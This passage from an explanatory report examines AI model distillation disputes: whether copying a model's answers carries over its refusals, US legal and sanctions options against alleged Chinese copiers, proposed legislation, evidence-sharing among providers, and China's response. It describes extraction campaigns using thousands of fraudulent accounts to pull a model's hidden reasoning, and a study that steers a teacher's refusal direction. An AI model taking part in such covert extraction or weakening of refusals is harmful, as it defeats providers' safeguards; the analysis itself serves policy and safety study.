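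Copying could even leave a model less dangerous in some fields. If Claude refuses to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, then text copied from Claude contains few examples of how to write them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's results in the British and American tests. K3 reached the most serious level of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. But K3 may have scored lower because it is a weaker model. The theory also has trouble explaining GLM-5.3, which is very good at exploits even though Anthropic accuses its developer, Z.AI, of copying too.

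The best argument that copying makes a difference is that it can leave defenders less time to repair software. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3, and at first gave Mythos only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They can find and repair more in each month before an equally capable open model appears. If copying brought GLM-5.3 forward by two months, defenders lost two months, even if Z.AI would eventually have built an equally capable model without copying. The harm due to copying is then the harm done in those two months, rather than all the harm people ever do with the model.

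Measuring the effect on safeguards takes a different comparison. Researchers would start with one base model and train two students on the same tasks, using the suspected teacher's answers for one and equally good answers from another source for the other. Both students would then get the same safety training. If H is the share of harmful requests that a student helps with, the part due to the teacher is

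$$H_{\text{teacher}} - H_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the base model helps with 2% of harmful requests, the control with 8%, and the student taught by Claude with 9%. Of the student's seven-point increase over the base model, six points come from training on harmless tasks in general and one from using Claude. Comparing the student only with the base model would wrongly attribute all seven points to copying.

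*Imprinting* already comes close to this design, because its teachers answered the same questions correctly but differed in their attitude to harm. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) uses a method that allows a finer comparison. While a teacher writes, researchers add a multiple α of the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to refusing. A negative α weakens the teacher's refusals and a positive one strengthens them, with no retraining. Researchers can then train students on text written at several values of α and measure how closely the students' refusals follow it. If the students refuse equally often at every value, refusals don't pass through answers, but if their refusals follow α closely, a model copied from a careful teacher should keep some of that care, and Anthropic's claim would need qualifying.

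## Law, sanctions and the dispute between governments

A provider that identifies a copier can close its accounts, but punishing the copier takes a court or a government. Distillation is not illegal as a training method, as The Straits Times notes, though a company might still break the law in how it gets the answers. Neither Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an analysis of the early US response, nor Reuters' November review of Chinese documents mentions any provider suing an accused Chinese laboratory. The legal arguments therefore rest on cases about other things, such as telephone listings and insurance quotes.

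### Breach of the terms of use

Breach of contract looks like the easiest claim, because Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing model and whoever opened the account accepted them. But Anthropic would have to prove that this person acted for the laboratory, which is hard. A laboratory that buys from a transfer station has no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could sue the station, which may be a few people using other people's identities. It could also accuse the laboratory of inducing the station to break its contract, but it would then have to prove that the laboratory knew about the terms and intended the station to break them.

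American courts also disagree about whether a contract can restrict the use of text that the seller doesn't own. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, when they amount to a private form of copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence restricting the use of telephone listings, which copyright does not protect, because a contract binds only the people who accept it. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly because X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users.

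AI providers are in a position closer to ProCD's, since they sell answers to customers who accept terms, whereas Bright Data collected posts that anyone could see. But the providers' terms also give customers ownership of the answers, which makes it awkward for the providers to claim control over those answers later.

Even a provider that won its case might not recover much. A copier who paid full price has already compensated the provider for the answers. To claim lost profits, the provider would have to show how much worse the rival model would have been without those answers, which only the copier could test.

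### Whether buying answers can steal a secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. It expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. A company that buys a model's answers in its own name and studies them is doing something close to reverse engineering. If it uses false names and hides its location, the provider can argue that this is misrepresentation.

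*Compulife v. Newman* is the most useful precedent for providers. A programmer working for a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could ask for one. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting public quotes on that scale could be improper, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitor.

Distillation is only partly comparable to the copying in Compulife, where a bot reconstructed part of an existing secret database. Claude's answers aren't stored in a database, and a copier acquires an ability that Anthropic sells to the public, which a court might not consider a secret. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for a secret because providers try to withhold them. Anthropic's claim that Z.AI extracted Claude's reasoning is therefore a more promising basis for a trade-secret case than a claim that someone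 collected many ordinary answers.

When resellers stand between the provider and the buyer, the hardest thing to prove is what the buyer knew. The Act covers a company that acquires a secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. A laboratory that buys recorded conversations could say it believed the seller had the right to sell them.

### Copyright and computer access

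Copyright is the weakest route. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that American copyright requires a human author, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself is probably not protected. If a customer's own writing survives in the answer, the customer has the better claim to that part. Anthropic's terms transfer its rights only to customers who comply, but that helps Anthropic only if it had rights to transfer. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI output, but not in favour of providers. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image and gave it to the person who had written the prompts. On that reasoning, a copier might own the answers it collected. Even a provider that held a copyright would need to show that the hidden customer copied those particular texts and did not find them on the web.

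The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids using a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation covers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money did not violate the Act. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account probably doesn't violate the Act by saving a model's answers to train a rival model.

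The provider has a stronger case once it has told a company to stop using its service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation because Power kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a letter demanding that it stop. An AI provider would have to prove that the company it had excluded was behind the new accounts and that the company knew it had been excluded. Closing an account opened under an invented name proves neither, but a letter addressed to the company costs almost nothing and would at least show that it knew.

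A lawsuit could in principle give a provider evidence it lacks, because American courts can order a defendant to hand over training records. But Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The provider would also have to let the defendant's lawyers examine its logs and detection methods. These are good reasons to ask the US government for sanctions instead, since officials can impose them without holding a trial or publishing their evidence.

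### From a memo to a threat

On 23 April 2026, the White House addressed the copying of AI models in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal departments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memo committed the government to sharing information with AI companies about copiers and their methods, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo doesn't name any companies.

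The government was more specific in private. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the threat public on 23 July, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to such theft. His warning therefore depends on whether the distillation counts as theft, which is also the unsettled question in a trade-secret lawsuit.

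Some of the accused companies are already on American blacklists, but for other reasons:

| Measure | What it does | Use against companies accused of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Requires a licence to send a company US goods, software or technology | SenseTime since 2019, over surveillance; Z.AI since January 2025, over alleged military work |
| Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" | Bars Defense Department contracts | Alibaba since June 2026 |
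| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Allows sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets | None in the October 2026 sanctions, which concerned documents taken from Google |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Lets the president freeze assets and forbid transactions | Proposed in the House distillation bill |

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department still hadn't published the listing by June 2026, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Listings for more than 100 other companies were also pending. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. The department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six affiliates in November.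 The reason was suspected diversion of chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

Putting DeepSeek on the list might not stop it from copying. By Anthropic's account, Z.AI was still extracting Claude's reasoning well over a year after its own listing. The list controls exports of goods, software and technology, and a model's answer looks more like a service. Just Security points out that a listing would still make American cloud companies and API resellers screen their customers more carefully. Freezing a laboratory's assets and forbidding transactions with it would go much further. A laboratory that already hides its identity could continue to do so, but American companies that supply it could then face penalties for dealing with it at all.

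The October sanctions show how broadly Washington can use trade-secret law when it can identify the thief. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets, and a judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced him to a year in prison. The State Department then sanctioned his start-up, Zhisuan, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related companies, for allegedly providing seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) calls the sanctions the law's first use against Chinese entities. To use the law against a distiller, officials would have to decide that the copied answers contained trade secrets, but they wouldn't have to convince a jury.

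### What Congress has proposed

The main bill on copying is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed it in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on the 22nd. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify companies that had extracted abilities from American models and the networks that sold them fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers and report on how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which providers cannot determine from their logs. A committee of officials would vote on adding the listed companies and some of their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security considers that choice useful because a president who can postpone sanctions can use them in bargaining.

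Critics quoted by 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. A company can rewrite these private contracts at will, so a change in Anthropic's terms could change which foreign companies risk federal sanctions. The critics would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Their narrower definition would exclude a researcher who broke a term by accident but still cover most of the campaigns Anthropic has described, since those allegedly relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts.

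The bill looks unlikely to pass in this Congress. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reports that congressional leaders cleared three other bills for the defence package in early December, all about chips and chipmaking equipment. Her report doesn't mention the distillation bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

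A smaller bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them. It went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Sharing evidence between competitors

When a campaign spreads its requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini, each provider sees only part of it. If 30 accounts at each company used the same payment cards, each company might overlook its own 30, but together they would see all 90. The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange such information by April. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported that month that the companies were sharing little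 because they didn't know what antitrust law allowed.

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging the network addresses of fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, because it helps each company protect itself and reveals nothing about prices. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier. If Anthropic wrongly flagged a small software firm and all three companies closed its accounts, the firm would lose most of its possible suppliers at once. The providers also have a commercial reason to agree on a broad definition of copying, since it could exclude new competitors as well as fraudsters. They could reduce both risks by sharing technical clues and letting each company decide for itself about each account.

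An article in Just Security, whose author's organisation has asked the antitrust agencies for guidance, proposes following the approach the government took to cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies said antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress created an exemption for it. That exemption, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026, fits distillation poorly. The 2015 law says that merely violating a consumer service's terms is not a cybersecurity threat. Violating commercial API terms may still count as one, but many copiers allegedly used ordinary subscriptions. There is therefore a case for a new exemption that names distillation.

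### The rule on rented computing power

On 19 November the Commerce Department began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators that already exceed the limit must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin.

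The rule does little to prevent distillation, because 760 such chips could train a model with 32 billion parameters on 13 million copied answers in about four and a half hours. It matters more for training large base models.

The rule also treats hidden customers more strictly than the law treats hidden buyers of a model's answers. It covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it also covers computing used to train models for such a company. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A similar duty for API resellers would make them responsible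 for resolving the provider's uncertainty about who is asking, but it would be much harder to carry out, because resellers accept new customers far more often than data centres rent out 760 chips.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill that would give it authority to regulate such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this suggests that the department thought it needed a new law.

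### China's position

In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Their stated position is close to Bessent's, because he also threatened sanctions only for theft, but the two governments disagree about what counts as theft. Chinese developers seem unsure what is acceptable. According to The Straits Times, one person familiar with the discussions said developers had asked Beijing's industry regulator to explain where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins.

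Beijing publicly rejects the accusations and treats them as an excuse to hold China back. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI. When Washington imposed the sanctions over Google's secrets, China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with "so-called" theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

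A week after those sanctions, the ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who take Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let it ban them from investing in China, trading with it or entering the country. Beijing has used such powers cautiously so far. After the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list in June, China restricted 56 American entities, mostly in defence, where the two countries already traded little. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Control And Government Procurement Restrictions On Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) suggests that China wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

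Both presidents have also had reasons to keep the dispute from spreading. At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a November dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's account did not mention AI chips and that the White House had not yet published its own. Neither article reports any agreement on distillation. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, which gives both sides a reason to delay new penalties.

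### American companies that copy Chinese models

Chinese officials can point to American companies that also use distillation. For example, the South China Morning Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's answers in training Inkling. This supports the argument that distillation is standard practice, but it is a weaker answer to the accusation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

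Moonshot published K2.5's parameters under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. It allows commercial use and requires only the largest commercial users to display the Kimi name. It does not forbid training on the model's answers. If Thinking Machines downloaded K2.5 and ran it on its own computers, it needed neither an account nor Moonshot's approval. If it bought the answers through Moonshot's API, the API's terms of service also applied. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify which Thinking Machines did.

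The owner's permission matters more than the companies' nationality. Moonshot lets others build on its model, but Anthropic does not. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot had to deceive the owner of the model it copied, while the company that built on Moonshot's model did not, though both may have saved the same amount of work.

The two cases may also be connected. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of copying Claude, and if Moonshot used some of Claude's answers to train K2.5, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly. Thinking Machines would not have broken Anthropic's terms, because downloading Kimi doesn't involve accepting them. Sanctions on Moonshot could still cause Thinking Machines trouble. Just Security warns that freezing Chinese laboratories' assets would raise hard questions for American companies whose products are built on those laboratories' open models.

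### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics see hypocrisy in Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaints about copying, because both companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and scraped web articles. American developers have replied in court that training on published work is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, because a model learns from books and does not republish them. On distillation, they and their supporters stress that copiers use deception to benefit from very expensive research.

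In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The judge separated learning from a text from the way a company acquires it, and providers need the same distinction to object to distillers. By that standard, Anthropic can consistently object to fraudulent accounts while defending training on books it bought, but it can't very well claim that it always acquired its own material properly.

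Laboratories find it harder to make the argument about competition consistently. The authors had complained that Claude would flood the market with competing books, and the judge answered that they might as well object to teaching schoolchildren to write. If learning from an author to compete with her is acceptable, a laboratory needs some other reason to object when a rival learns from its model. American law hasn't settled the point, because another judge in the same court, who ruled for Meta that week, thought a flood of competing works could often make training unlawful.

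Authors have a stronger copyright case against the laboratories than the laboratories have against copiers, because people wrote the books and a model wrote the answers. The laboratories have a stronger case on deception than the owners of pages that anyone could read without an account. A Chinese company can fairly call its accusers inconsistent, but that doesn't answer the claim that it opened thousands of accounts under false names.
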